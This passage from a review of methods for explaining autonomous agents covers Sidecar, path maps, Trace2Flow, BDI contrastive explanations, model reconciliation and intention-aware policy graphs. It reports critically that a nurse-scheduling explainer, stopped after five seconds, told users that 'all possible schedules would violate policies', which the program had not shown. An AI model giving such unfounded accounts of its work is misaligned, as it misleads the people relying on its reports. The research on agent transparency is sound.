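Agents often make such choices without consulting anyone. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code, the agent used in most of their sessions, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. These choices can reverse a result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents working from different research perspectives produced 4,392 analyses of the same survey data on immigration and welfare. The estimated effects ranged from negative to positive, with no major methodological errors to explain the difference.

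An agent could ask the user about every open point, but the interruptions would defeat much of the purpose of delegating the task. It could also guess the user's preferences from past behaviour, though it will never have all the relevant information. Researchers have recently tried letting the agent carry on and then show the user the choices it has made.

### Explanations during the wait

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call agent micro-waits, when a user waits up to several minutes for an agent to finish. They interviewed 12 people who used agents daily at a large technology company about each person's two or three most recent waits.

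Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One had stopped a run after noticing the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly felt that watching was a waste of time, and they found the agents' reasoning hard to follow. One with no technical background said, "I basically trust it." Eleven sometimes switched to other work, which often held their attention for longer than they intended.

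Some participants had questions while the agent was running but no good place to ask them. If they opened a second chat, it had no information about the first. They wanted help that they could ignore, and disliked the idea of getting instructions from a system while they waited.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a browser extension that adds a second chat beside the main one. It reads the conversation, the agent's visible reasoning and the work produced so far, but it cannot change that work. Below the chat, it lists "decisions", which are choices the agent made that the request left open, and "explore" suggestions for what to do next. For example, if the user asks for a web page to organise a shared meal, Sidecar might point out that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes. Clicking the decision shows the relevant code. A language model writes these notes from the agent's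 record, so they may not be faithful.

Sixteen people each tried two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web applications. Each task lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers varied the order.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
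| Median rating for fragmented attention (out of 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Median rating for progress during the wait (out of 7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Median rating for mental demand (out of 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Participants opened 45 of the 112 decisions and suggestions that Sidecar listed, and 14 of the 16 typed in its chat. The decisions sometimes led to questions that people might not otherwise have asked. One participant saw how the agent had chosen to process audio and asked, "why is this API used?" (An API lets one program use another.) Six participants noticed unwanted choices while they could still stop the agent.

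Some of the extra mental effort went into thinking about the task itself, which participants welcomed, and the rest went into interpreting the suggestions and relating them to what the agent was doing. One participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead but described falling into a loop when new suggestions arrived before the last one was settled. The right level of detail also varied. A designer did not care which algorithm the agent had picked and would rather have known where it got the spacing and the font.

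The version without Sidecar had no second chat, so the study cannot separate the effect of listing decisions from that of having somewhere to ask questions. It also measured attention and the feeling of progress, which do not show whether people ended up with better videos or applications. Five participants said novelty contributed to their engagement, and the novelty may wear off after a few weeks.

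### Showing the paths not taken

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested explanations given after the agent has finished. An Agentic Path Map shows where the agent could have chosen differently and what each path would have produced. In the aquarium example, it would show the teacher the prices for residents and non-residents side by side.

They tried the idea on 48 novice data analysts, who knew some statistics but could not have worked out a full set of alternative analyses. Each participant considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, specified by human experts and carried out by an AI agent, with results ranging from negative to positive.

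Participants first gave their own estimate of the answer. For one of the questions they then saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other they saw a map of either three or nine analyses. Afterwards they gave a new estimate. The researchers measured how far people deferred to an extreme result with a standard formula called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

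A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and 1 means adopting it completely. Someone who starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has a weight of 0.5. For the maps, the formula used the extreme towards which the participant moved as the displayed result.

Seeing several paths lowered the weight by an average of 0.28 (credible interval 0.15 to 0.41). Participants also spent about 138 seconds longer on the review. On nine-point scales, they rated the material 0.67 points more difficult and its presentation 0.41 points more burdensome. About two-thirds still preferred the map. Nine paths seemed to help little more than three, but with only 24 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

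Few participants came up with alternatives on their own. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific statistical model or an additional variable to control for. Ten others wanted to change the model or the variables but did not say how. One blamed being "kind of rusty" for not thinking of suitable methods. This supports showing alternatives without waiting for users to ask, at least when they are not experts in the task.

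The size of the effect should be treated with caution because the single analysis was always an extreme one. A real agent would often return something closer to the middle, and a user who relied on that would be less far off. It is also unsurprising that people hold less extreme views after seeing a range of results. The study shows that people deferred less to one result, but it can't show that they became more accurate, because there was no known correct answer. A further difficulty is that, in a working product, the agent itself would have to identify the alternatives worth showing.

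### Checking a finished run

A user may also need to check whether the agent did what they asked (item A5 on Bansal and colleagues' list). In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42 people who used agents at least weekly. The respondents reported trouble understanding what an agent had done, verifying the result and locating errors. The researchers then built Trace2Flow, which turns the record of a finished run into a diagram. Each box is a step, and the user can open it to see its input and output.

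Twenty regular agent users reviewed replays of finished runs, sometimes with the diagram and sometimes with only the chat, its list of completed steps and the output. Each run contained a mistake, either in the prompt or in what the agent did with it. They correctly judged whether the task had succeeded in 65% of sessions with the diagram (15 of 23) and 30% of sessions without it (7 of 23).

The diagram helped most when the mistake changed the diagram's shape. In one task, the prompt had mixed up which news articles should go to the messaging service Slack and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six participants noticed this with the diagram, compared with one of six without it. The diagram helped much less when an agent screening job applicants mistook a fictional place for a real one in Europe. Three of six participants caught that mistake with the diagram and two of six without it, because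 the steps were all correct and the error was in a single fact.

Reviewers who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet and assumed that the task had worked. Those who compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. The diagram may therefore be most useful as something to check the output against. But every run contained a mistake, so the study could not test whether the diagram also leads people to doubt correct work.

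## Explaining every agent by its beliefs, goals and preferences

A diagram of an agent's steps can help people find a mistake, but it doesn't show why the agent took those steps. When people explain their own actions, they usually mention what they wanted, believed, and liked or disliked, which the psychologist Bertram Malle calls desires, beliefs and valuings. In *Why Bad Coffee?* (2022), Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues argue that autonomous systems should explain their behaviour in the same terms. People already know how to interpret such reasons, and experiments have found that they also use them to explain what robots do. Users would therefore not have to learn a new vocabulary for each machine.

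Winikoff and colleagues also report two surveys. In the first, 109 people read about someone choosing between three sources of coffee and ranked five explanations of the choice. Their favourites were one that combined valuings with beliefs and one that made a specific comparison, such as that this coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. In the second, about a software personal assistant, people tended to rank an explanation higher if it included a valuing, and this mattered more than whether it included a belief or a goal. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, add that explanations with a single factor seem too short. But apart from beliefs, goals and valuings, the explanations contained only one other element, a link between steps, such as going to the kitchen in order to get coffee. It appeared in the second survey,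 and people did not prefer explanations that included it. The surveys therefore don't show whether people would prefer an explanation in quite different terms.

### The goal-plan tree

To produce such explanations automatically, the explainer uses a goal-plan tree, a diagram of an agent's goals, the alternative ways to reach each one and the actions these involve. Engineers can draw the programs of many kinds of BDI agent in this form. Each action can have preconditions, which must be true before the agent can do it, and postconditions, which are true afterwards. To reach a goal, the agent must either complete all the branches below it, sometimes in a fixed order, or choose one of them. Each option can have a condition that determines when it is available.

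The standard example is an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen coffee is free but poor, a colleague called Ann has a decent pod machine in her office, and the shop sells good but expensive coffee.

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Fetch own card, if the agent has one
      - Borrow a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
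    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office (in order)
    - Go to the office
    - Take a pod
    - Get the coffee
  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money (in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get the coffee

### Answering "why did you do X?"

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes how to collect the factors that explain an action X. The procedure starts with goals, moving up the goal tree from X and including each goal along the way, except those that only offer a choice. Those goals add nothing because the chosen option already implies them. For example, "I wanted kitchen coffee" implies "I wanted coffee".

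The procedure includes beliefs about the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, unless an earlier step was bound to make them true. For example, being at the shop does not help explain why the agent bought coffee there, since the agent went there to buy it. The procedure also includes the conditions on X and on the goals above it, and the failed conditions that ruled out other options at each choice on the way down to X. If the agent tries its options in a fixed order, the procedure includes only the failed conditions of the options before the chosen one. If the options are mutually exclusive, it includes no failed conditions, because the chosen option's condition already implies that the others were false.

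Finally, if the agent had another option at a choice, the procedure adds that the agent preferred the option it took.

Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Ann is out, a colleague's card is available and the agent has money. If a user asks, "Why did you fetch your own card?", the full answer has six factors.

| Factor | Why it is in the full answer | Kept if the foil is "borrow a colleague's card"? |
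|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | It is a goal above the action | No |
| I had my own card | The action requires it | Yes |
| A staff card was available | The kitchen option requires it | No |
| Ann was not in her office | This ruled out office coffee | No |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | The colleague's card was also available | Yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | The shop was also available | No |

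The last column shows the answer when the user asks, "why did you fetch your own card instead of borrowing a colleague's?" Winikoff uses the foil, here borrowing a colleague's card, to filter the full answer. Both actions lead to kitchen coffee, so that goal cannot explain the choice between them, and neither can anything else above the point where the two branches divide. The filter keeps the choice made at that point and whatever lies below it on the branch the agent took. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that a user who asks about this action found nothing odd in the ones before it. The remaining explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

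How much the filter removes depends on where the branches divide. If the user asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the branches divide at the top of the tree and the rules keep all six factors. The answer would still mention that Ann was out, which is irrelevant to the choice between the kitchen and the shop.

When the user does not state a foil, the procedure works out an answer for every valid foil, meaning anything the agent did not do but could have done instead. It then combines these answers, dropping a factor only if every foil would exclude it. Checking fully what the agent could have done would mean exploring all its possible runs, so as a shortcut Winikoff counts an alternative as valid if it and the action being explained are both possible first steps of competing options. For fetching the card, the valid foils are borrowing a card, going to the office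 and going to the shop. The answer for the shop includes all six factors, so the combined answer is no shorter than the full one. Going to the kitchen has no valid foil under this rule because it is the second step of its option, so the explainer would have to fall back on the full answer if asked "why did you go to the kitchen?"

This is a practical weakness, since nearly three-quarters of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected for household robots named no foil.

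### How long the answers get

Winikoff measured how many fewer factors a contrastive answer contains than a full one, using 1,000 randomly generated trees with proportions taken from an earlier tree for a pancake-making robot. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, with two to five branches per goal and a maximum depth of five. A program counted the factors in both answers for every action and each of its valid foils.

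Once full answers had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length however long the full answer became. This makes sense because a full answer includes factors from every level above the action and from the actions before it, while a contrastive answer leaves out most of what the action and the foil share. Two trees from a programming competition, for an elevator controller and a logistics system, also gave contrastive answers that were much shorter than the full ones.

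The filter can only remove factors, so the test could show how much shorter the answers get but not whether they ever get longer. The test also used one foil at a time, as if the user had named it, so it provides little evidence about unstated foils. The conditions in the random trees were meaningless placeholders, so it is unclear whether the filter kept the right factors. Winikoff's own survey of users gave mixed results on whether people prefer the shorter answers.

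### What the decision log has to contain

The tree describes what an agent can do, so the explainer also needs a record of what it did. In *AgentSpeaX* (2026), Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues point out that the original procedure ignores time, which causes problems when an agent repeats an action or returns to the same goal. Their version attaches a time to each factor and requires a log of the agent's beliefs, the plans it adopted and the steps it carried out, all with times. In their example, a cleaning robot's explanation of why it picked up some rubbish includes its beliefs that there was no rubbish at its location at time 1 and that there was some at time 2. Without the times, these beliefs would contradict each other.

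Preferences are harder to recover. Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents, considers plans in the order they appear in the program and takes the first one whose condition holds, so the agent never compares the plans that would have worked. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues therefore produce valuings for Jason agents only when someone supplies extra information about preferences. Explanations of an ordinary Jason program lack the kind of reason that people in the surveys liked most.

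Programmers can add information about preferences to an agent. In the original coffee example, each option has labels for quality, cost and distance, and the agent can explain that it chose the shop because quality matters most. *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, describes BDI agents that take a user's preferences and values into account when they select plans. In such an agent, "I preferred the shop" reports a comparison the agent made. Without that information, the procedure infers the preference from the choice, and it would give the same answer even if the program had picked an option at random.

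Davies and Esfandiari use the log differently in *Ex-Plan*. One of their examples is a household robot that orders beer online instead of getting it from the fridge. Under Winikoff's procedure, the explanation would be that there was no beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan finds the log entry where the robot stopped believing there was beer, and the later entry where it chose the plan to order some as a result. This comes closer to answering "how did you know?", which people rated among the most important questions for a household robot. But they acknowledge that if both plans had been possible, their method could not explain the choice unless the log recorded a reason for it.

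### Planners and the user's picture of the task

A planner seems to fit the vocabulary of beliefs, goals and preferences fairly well. It has a goal, its description of the current state resembles a set of beliefs, and the costs it assigns to actions resemble preferences. But it doesn't choose from a tree of options that a programmer wrote. It may choose a plan because every other plan has a higher total cost, and the explanation "I preferred this plan" would then be true but useless.

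In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) start instead from the user's understanding of the task. They call an explanation given purely in terms of the agent's own model a "soliloquy", and argue that a plan puzzles people when their model of the task differs from the agent's. The explanation should correct the user's model until the plan makes sense, an approach known as model reconciliation.

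Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of Fetch, a robot that can topple over if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who doesn't know this thinks the tucking is a wasted step. Telling the user that the robot can only move with its arm tucked is enough to explain the step.

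More formally, an explanation is a set of changes to the user's model that meets this condition:

cost of the agent's plan in the corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in the corrected model

The user can then think of no better plan. To find the smallest set of corrections that achieves this, a program starts from the user's model and tries corrections one at a time, then in larger combinations, until the corrected model allows no better plan. This can take a long time because the program has to check for a better plan after each change.

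The smallest correction can also stop explaining the plan later. If the user learns that the torso must also be down before the robot can move, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. An explanation that gives both facts from the start is more robust, because the plan then remains the best one whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. There may also be several smallest corrections, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

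Some evidence suggests that people explain plans this way themselves. In a follow-up study, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), participants saw a map, a route and a teammate's differing map, and explained 12 plans by marking corrections. Sreedharan and colleagues report that most explanations matched the types in their theory, and that people asked to reveal as little as possible mostly gave the smallest sufficient correction. However, participants had been told to make sure the plan was correct and optimal on the teammate's updated map. This is close to the definition of model reconciliation, so the match is not very surprising.

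A larger difficulty is that the method requires a model of what the user believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for assistive robots, because users would have to spell out their whole mental model. It instead uses a language model to predict how the user's mental model differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's data. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether plans need to be optimal. For hybrid systems, which combine separate steps with continuous change, no algorithm can find the optimal plan in every case.

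Other methods need only the user's question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a contrastive question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) does something similar for a program that schedules nurses according to written rules, with penalty points for breaking them. If a user asks why a nurse, Zelda, has Saturday 3 February off, the explainer runs the scheduler again with that day off forbidden. The new schedule breaks the rule that Zelda's first day off should be a Saturday, so the explainer gives that rule as the reason. This method needs no hand-drawn goal-plan tree, because the rules and penalties already specify what the agent is meant to prefer.

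In the second example, a user asks why another nurse, Howard, did not get a day shift. The scheduler could not finish its search, so the explainer stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found, which broke a colleague's preference. The explainer nevertheless answers that "all possible schedules would violate policies", which the program had not established. Nine of 12 people surveyed found this explanation clear on first reading, though five wanted more information.

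These methods can express a planner's reasons as goals, beliefs and preferences, but in model reconciliation the user's beliefs matter most. "I believed that I had to tuck my arm" is accurate for Fetch, but it helps only because the user believed otherwise. Winikoff's procedure has no model of the user beyond the foil.

### Does the agent really have beliefs?

Some people will object to a coffee machine or a robot that talks about what it wants and believes. These words normally describe minds, so they could lead users to expect feelings, common sense or responsibility that the system does not have.

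An explanation that cites the beliefs, desires or intentions of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent can be true or false whether or not the agent has a mind, because these terms name the program's main data structures. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the terms to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planning agents, which drew on everyday psychology. In BDI software, "I believed Ann was out" means that the agent checked an entry about Ann before choosing a plan. Anyone with access to the program can test this by looking up the entry, changing it and seeing whether the agent does something else.

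The reply works less well for valuings. Malle defines these as positive or negative feelings towards an action or its outcome, and ranking coffee by quality involves no feeling. A Jason agent may not even have a ranking, in which case "My programmer listed this plan first" would be a more faithful answer than "I preferred it", though it would probably satisfy fewer users.

### What trained policies and language models lack

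The reply also requires the agent to have the relevant data structures. A trained policy's action scores might support "I preferred left to right", but the policy has no stated goals or conditions, so an explainer could supply at most one of the three kinds of factor. Sreedharan and colleagues note that systems that learn from data often have internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary. One remedy is to train the system to translate them into terms people have agreed on, but someone would then have to check the translation.

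A language-model agent's transcript may mention many goals and reasons, but the agent has no fixed set of plans whose conditions it checks before it acts. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues warn that plans generated by language models have no stable symbolic structure, which makes decisions harder to trace. If such an agent books a train and its transcript never mentions flights, the explainer cannot tell whether the agent ruled flights out, preferred the train or never considered flying. Winikoff's procedure would need to give a different answer in each case.

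One way to keep the vocabulary of beliefs, goals and preferences is to put a BDI agent in charge of the other parts. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a BDI agent makes a robot's main decisions from sensor data and user-defined plans, and an explainer answers questions from the agent's log. If someone asks why the robot isn't doing something, the explainer can start a "dry run" of the agent's reasoning to find what is blocking the relevant plan. This would work for the BDI agent's own decisions. If a neural network wrongly reports that the path is clear, the log shows that the agent believed it, but not why the network got it wrong.

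Rebuilding an existing agent in this way may be impractical, or impossible for anyone but its maker. Winikoff suggests that his method might extend to other agents if the explainer ascribed beliefs and intentions to them based on their observed behaviour.

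## Explaining any agent from its observed behaviour

An explainer that used only an agent's observed behaviour would work without anyone rebuilding the agent or reading its code. Many agents are closed to the people who want explanations of them. An insurer, for example, can watch how a driverless taxi behaves but usually cannot inspect its software. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) points out that auditors of opaque models depend on the developers' goodwill. Because the approach is model-agnostic, it could also explain agents of any architecture, and it would need only new observations after a software update.

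*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for behavioural tests of AI agents, calls an agent's sequence of actions "perhaps the most direct window" into its strategy. It adds that interpreting these sequences by hand is slow and subjective. The methods below use counts instead.

### Policy graphs

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) develops the approach for robots that work alongside people and applies it to controllers made of hand-written rules and to trained policies, including deep neural networks.

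The method starts from records of the agent's behaviour, each giving a state, the action the agent took and the state that followed. A raw state may be a long list of positions and speeds, so someone first writes predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a state, such as "the robot is holding a cup". A program then replaces each raw state with the predicates that are true of it, so that thousands of slightly different positions become a single readable state.

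The program then counts how often each thing happened:

P(a | s) = times the agent took action a in state s / times it was in s

P(s′, a | s) = times it took a in s and arrived in s′ / times it was in s

The result is a policy graph, a simplified map of the agent's behaviour. Its points are states, and its links show how often each action and transition occurred. The graph describes both the agent's choices and their effects on the world.

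An explainer can use the graph to answer three questions. To answer "when do you do a?", it gathers the states in which the agent takes that action, finds a short combination of predicates that separates them from the other states, and puts it into a sentence template. The answer might be that the robot moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part. To answer "why did you do a in state s?", it compares s with similar states in which the agent acted differently and names the predicates that differ. To answer "what will you do when X?", it looks up the observed states in which X is true and reports what the agent usually does in them.

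These answers describe the agent's circumstances but not its purpose. A robot that moved north because it was south of the delivery area was presumably trying to deliver the part, but the basic graph doesn't include that goal.

### Ascribing desires and intentions

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add purposes to the graph. Someone who knows the task proposes desires that the agent might have. Each desire consists of a set of states, S_d, and an action, a_d, that would fulfil the desire in those states. For a care robot's desire to give someone a drink, S_d could be all states in which the robot is holding a full cup beside the person, and a_d could be "hand over". Each desire is a hypothesis that can be checked against the counts. If they show that the robot often holds a full cup beside the person but never hands it over, the proposed desire does not describe its behaviour.

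An agent spends little of its time in states where it can fulfil a desire immediately, so the explainer also has to account for the steps leading there. It does this with intentions. The intention to fulfil desire d from state s is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil it:

I_d(s) = sum of P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p), over every path p from s to a state in S_d

Here P(p) is the probability of following the whole path p, which the program calculates by multiplying the transition frequencies along it. The sum leaves out paths on which the agent fulfils the desire before the end, because counting repeated successes could push the total above 1. A graph with loops can have infinitely many paths, so the program works backwards from the target states and stops when a further contribution would be tiny, usually below 0.0001.

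Suppose observers watch the care robot start in the kitchen 100 times. It fills a cup in 50 of these runs and gives up in the other 50 because it finds no clean cup. It carries the full cup to the person in 40 runs and spills it in 10. Once beside the person, it hands over the drink in 36 runs and drives away in four. After any of these failures, the robot never returns to the task.

- Beside the person with a full cup, the intention is 36/40 = 0.9.
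- One step earlier, holding the full cup in the kitchen, it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
- At the start, it is 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36.

The explainer attributes an intention to the agent only when this value reaches a commitment threshold, C, which the user sets. If C is 0.5, the explainer would not report at the start that the robot intends to give the person a drink, but it would report this after the robot has filled the cup.

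If a user asks what the agent intends to do, the explainer lists every desire whose value reaches the threshold. If the user asks how the agent intends to do it, the explainer repeatedly picks the next state with the highest intention and lists the actions along the way.

To answer "why did you do a?", the explainer calculates how much action a is expected to change the intention. An expected increase counts as a reason. If no increase is expected, the explainer checks whether the action could still have raised the intention, as buying a lottery ticket could for someone who wants money. If it could not, the action counts as unintentional.

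The first test is stricter than it looks because, before the agent reaches a target state, the intention is already an average over what it usually does next. An action therefore passes only if it leads to a higher expected intention than the agent's usual mix of actions. If a robot always carries a full cup straight to the person, the expected change in intention is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.72 = 0. The explainer would have to use the second test and answer that carrying the cup had a 0.8 chance of raising the intention by 0.18. This answer is correct, but few people who ask why the robot is carrying a cup would want it.

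### Interpretability and reliability

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use two measures of how well a graph and its desires explain an agent. Interpretability is the share of time the agent spends in states where the explainer ascribes at least one intention to it. Reliability is the probability that the agent will fulfil an intention once the explainer has ascribed it. They calculate reliability by averaging the intention over those states, weighted by how often each state occurs.

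Suppose the observers recorded the care robot for 1,000 time steps, most of which it spent on the charger, and each of the three states in the example lasts one step.

| Threshold | States with an ascribed intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Beside the person | 4% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | Also holding the full cup in the kitchen | 9% | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | Also at the start | 19% | 0.57 |

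Lowering the threshold lets the explainer account for more of the behaviour, but more of its answers are wrong. Adding desires can also raise interpretability.

Interpretability here measures only how often the explainer has an answer, not whether users understand it. Reliability comes from the graph's own probabilities, not from a comparison with new runs. It cannot fall below the threshold, because the explainer counts only states that reach it. With a threshold of 0.5, a reliability of 0.6 would be a weak result.

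### Cooks in a video game

The main tests used Overcooked-AI, a research version of a video game in which two cooks make onion soup on a grid. A cook puts three onions in a pot, waits, collects the soup in a dish and takes it to a service point. The tests used five kitchens. In Simple, the cooks share a cramped room with one pot. In Random 0, a counter separates them, and the cook on the left can only pass onions and dishes to the cook on the right, who has the pots. In Unident_s, the cooks are also separated, but each can do the whole job alone. Random 1 and Random 3 have narrow corridors where the cooks can block each other.

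The researchers trained new agents for each kitchen. The first pair was two policies that learned together by trial and error. In the second pair, a model trained to imitate human players worked with a policy trained to cooperate with it. As a baseline, the researchers replaced one of the first pair with a cook that moved at random. They built each policy graph from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps.

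The basic predicates described what the cook was holding, the state of the pots and the next move towards each item. Richer versions also described what the partner was holding, where the partner was, or both. The proposed desires were to put the first onion in an empty pot, add an onion to a pot that already had one, and serve soup.

With a threshold of 0.5, the explainer did best on the jointly trained policy on the pot side of Random 0, ascribing an intention to it 77% of the time with a reliability of 91%. In Simple, reliability was also very high, but the explainer ascribed an intention to cooks that specialised in serving only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game.

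The proposed desires could not explain the behaviour of the cook on the other side of the counter in Random 0, because that cook had no access to a pot or the service point. The researchers suggest adding desires it could fulfil, such as putting an onion on the counter.

They also failed to explain the cooperating policy in Unident_s, which never reached a state where it could fulfil any of them. From this, the researchers concluded that training had failed and the policy was behaving randomly. The team score had hidden this failure because the human-imitating partner did all the work, and the pair still scored 102 points on average, compared with 758 for the jointly trained pair.

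But an agent with no ascribed intentions may have no purpose, or it may have one that nobody has proposed. In both kitchens, the researchers needed to know more about the situation to tell which was true. An auditor of an unfamiliar agent might not have that knowledge.

Another weakness is that a high intention value can mean that success was likely whatever the agent did. The random cook's reliability was high because, from a few states, random moves would sooner or later fulfil a desire. In Simple, it was in those states less than 0.1% of the time, so its low interpretability score showed that the high reliability was misleading.

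*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, offers a way to account for how much an agent's choices affect its chance of reaching a goal. The method first calculates what that chance would be if the agent did its best to reach the goal, and what it would be if the agent did its best to avoid it. The difference between the two measures how much the agent's choices matter. The method then calculates where the agent's actual behaviour falls between them. If the two chances are 0.95 and 0.85, an agent with a 0.9 chance is only halfway between pursuing the goal and avoiding it. The calculation needs a model that predicts the results of any behaviour, and a record of one agent's actions isn't enough to provide that.

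### The choice of predicates and desires

The method needs no access to the agent, but its user must choose predicates that capture the right information. To test the predicates, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues used the graphs to play the game, choosing actions with the recorded frequencies. For the cooperating policy in Random 0, the pair's average score fell from 108 points to zero when the graph used basic predicates. When the predicates included the partner's position, the graph did about as well as the original policy.

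Interpretability and reliability differed little between these versions, even though one graph scored nothing in the game and another matched the original. A builder who checked only those two measures would have missed the first graph's failure.

Choosing predicates by how predictable they make the agent can also hide important behaviour. The paper gives the example of an imaginary agent that moves forward only at a green light, which appears 5% of the time. Predicates that merge green with yellow make its behaviour look more predictable on average than predicates that merge yellow with red. But merging green with yellow hides the fact that the agent always goes on green, which is the one thing a user needs to know about it.

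Software can choose the predicates instead, for example by splitting states wherever the agent's actions differ. The resulting categories, such as a "high" sugar level with an arbitrary cut-off, may be hard to interpret. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method called CAPS that builds a graph of abstract states and explains each one in a sentence. Even with readable descriptions, someone still has to decide which desires to test.

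Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to city traffic. They used 830 scenes of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They wrote 11 predicates, such as whether a pedestrian or crosswalk was ahead, and a list of safe and unsafe desires, ranging from keeping in lane to ignoring a stop sign. The explainer ascribed at least one intention 75.7% of the time, with a reliability of 92.0%. Most other intentions were rare compared with lane keeping, so these overall figures mainly reflect uneventful driving. The intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk, for example, appeared only 1.0% of the time.

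In one scene, another car cut in without signalling and the vehicle braked. When the researchers asked why it would brake, the explainer's answer was that braking had a 0.2 probability of raising the intention to change lane to the left by 0.008. This connection is nearly meaningless, but no better reason was available to the explainer. Most people would say that the vehicle braked to avoid a collision, which was not on the list of desires. Montese and colleagues propose adding it.

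Gaps in the data caused other errors. The map lacked part of a lane divider, so the explainer detected a lane change only after it had begun. The dataset also did not record the colour of traffic lights, and the researchers treated them all as red. They have not yet tested the explanations on users.

### Situations the observers never saw

In one game in Random 0, the cooperating policy was holding soup next to the service point but, instead of delivering it, kept turning and trying to interact with an onion on the counter. This state had not occurred in any of the 1,500 games used to build the graph, so the explainer had no data for it. The researchers guess that the policy had learned to keep the counter clear and had never encountered an onion there while carrying soup.

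A graph built from weeks of successful housework may contain no failures, such as dropped plates. This is a serious gap because people in Wachowiak and colleagues' study gave their highest ratings to questions about things going wrong. A graph can also go out of date. One built from observations of Waymo's cars before the August 2025 software release would have been wrong about what they did at a school bus afterwards.

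*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) describes a method that collects more data when a question requires it. The method handles questions about teams, such as why two robots do not remove an obstacle before one of them fights a fire alone. If no path in the graph matches the question, the robots might still act that way, so the program runs the policy again, starting with the states that best fit the question and, among those, the ones with the fewest observations. If it still finds no match, it explains what prevents the behaviour, such as a task that requires two robots. In a user study, people answered more questions correctly with these explanations than with those from an adapted earlier method.

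However, this requires the ability to restart the agents from chosen states, either directly or in a simulator. The method also uses the agents' rewards to detect when they have completed a task. An outside observer of a commercial robot would have neither this ability nor access to the robot's rewards.

Even a large set of observations is not enough to answer every contrastive question. If a user asks why the agent did not take some other action, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues can only compare the purpose that action would have served with the purpose of the action it took. If the agent rarely or never took the other action in that state, the graph contains little data for this comparison. They acknowledge that counterfactual questions need a causal model as well as statistics.

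### Language-model agents

Policy graphs assume that the current state is enough to predict what the agent will probably do next. This is doubtful for a language-model agent, whose next step can depend on anything in its transcript. *GraphACM* (2026) merges repeated runs of such an agent into one graph. It includes the agent's history in its definition of a state, because the agent may encounter the same environment having gathered different information in earlier steps.

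A language model can also write the categories that a person would otherwise have to supply. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort an agent's actions and their results into categories, merge categories with the same meaning and relabel every run. A second program arranged the runs in a tree and merged points with similar continuations, which produced a graph. Two steps with the same label can remain separate if different steps tend to follow them, so the graph keeps some of the relevant history. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) instead provides a fixed codebook with ten groups of actions, including planning, retrieval and reflecting.

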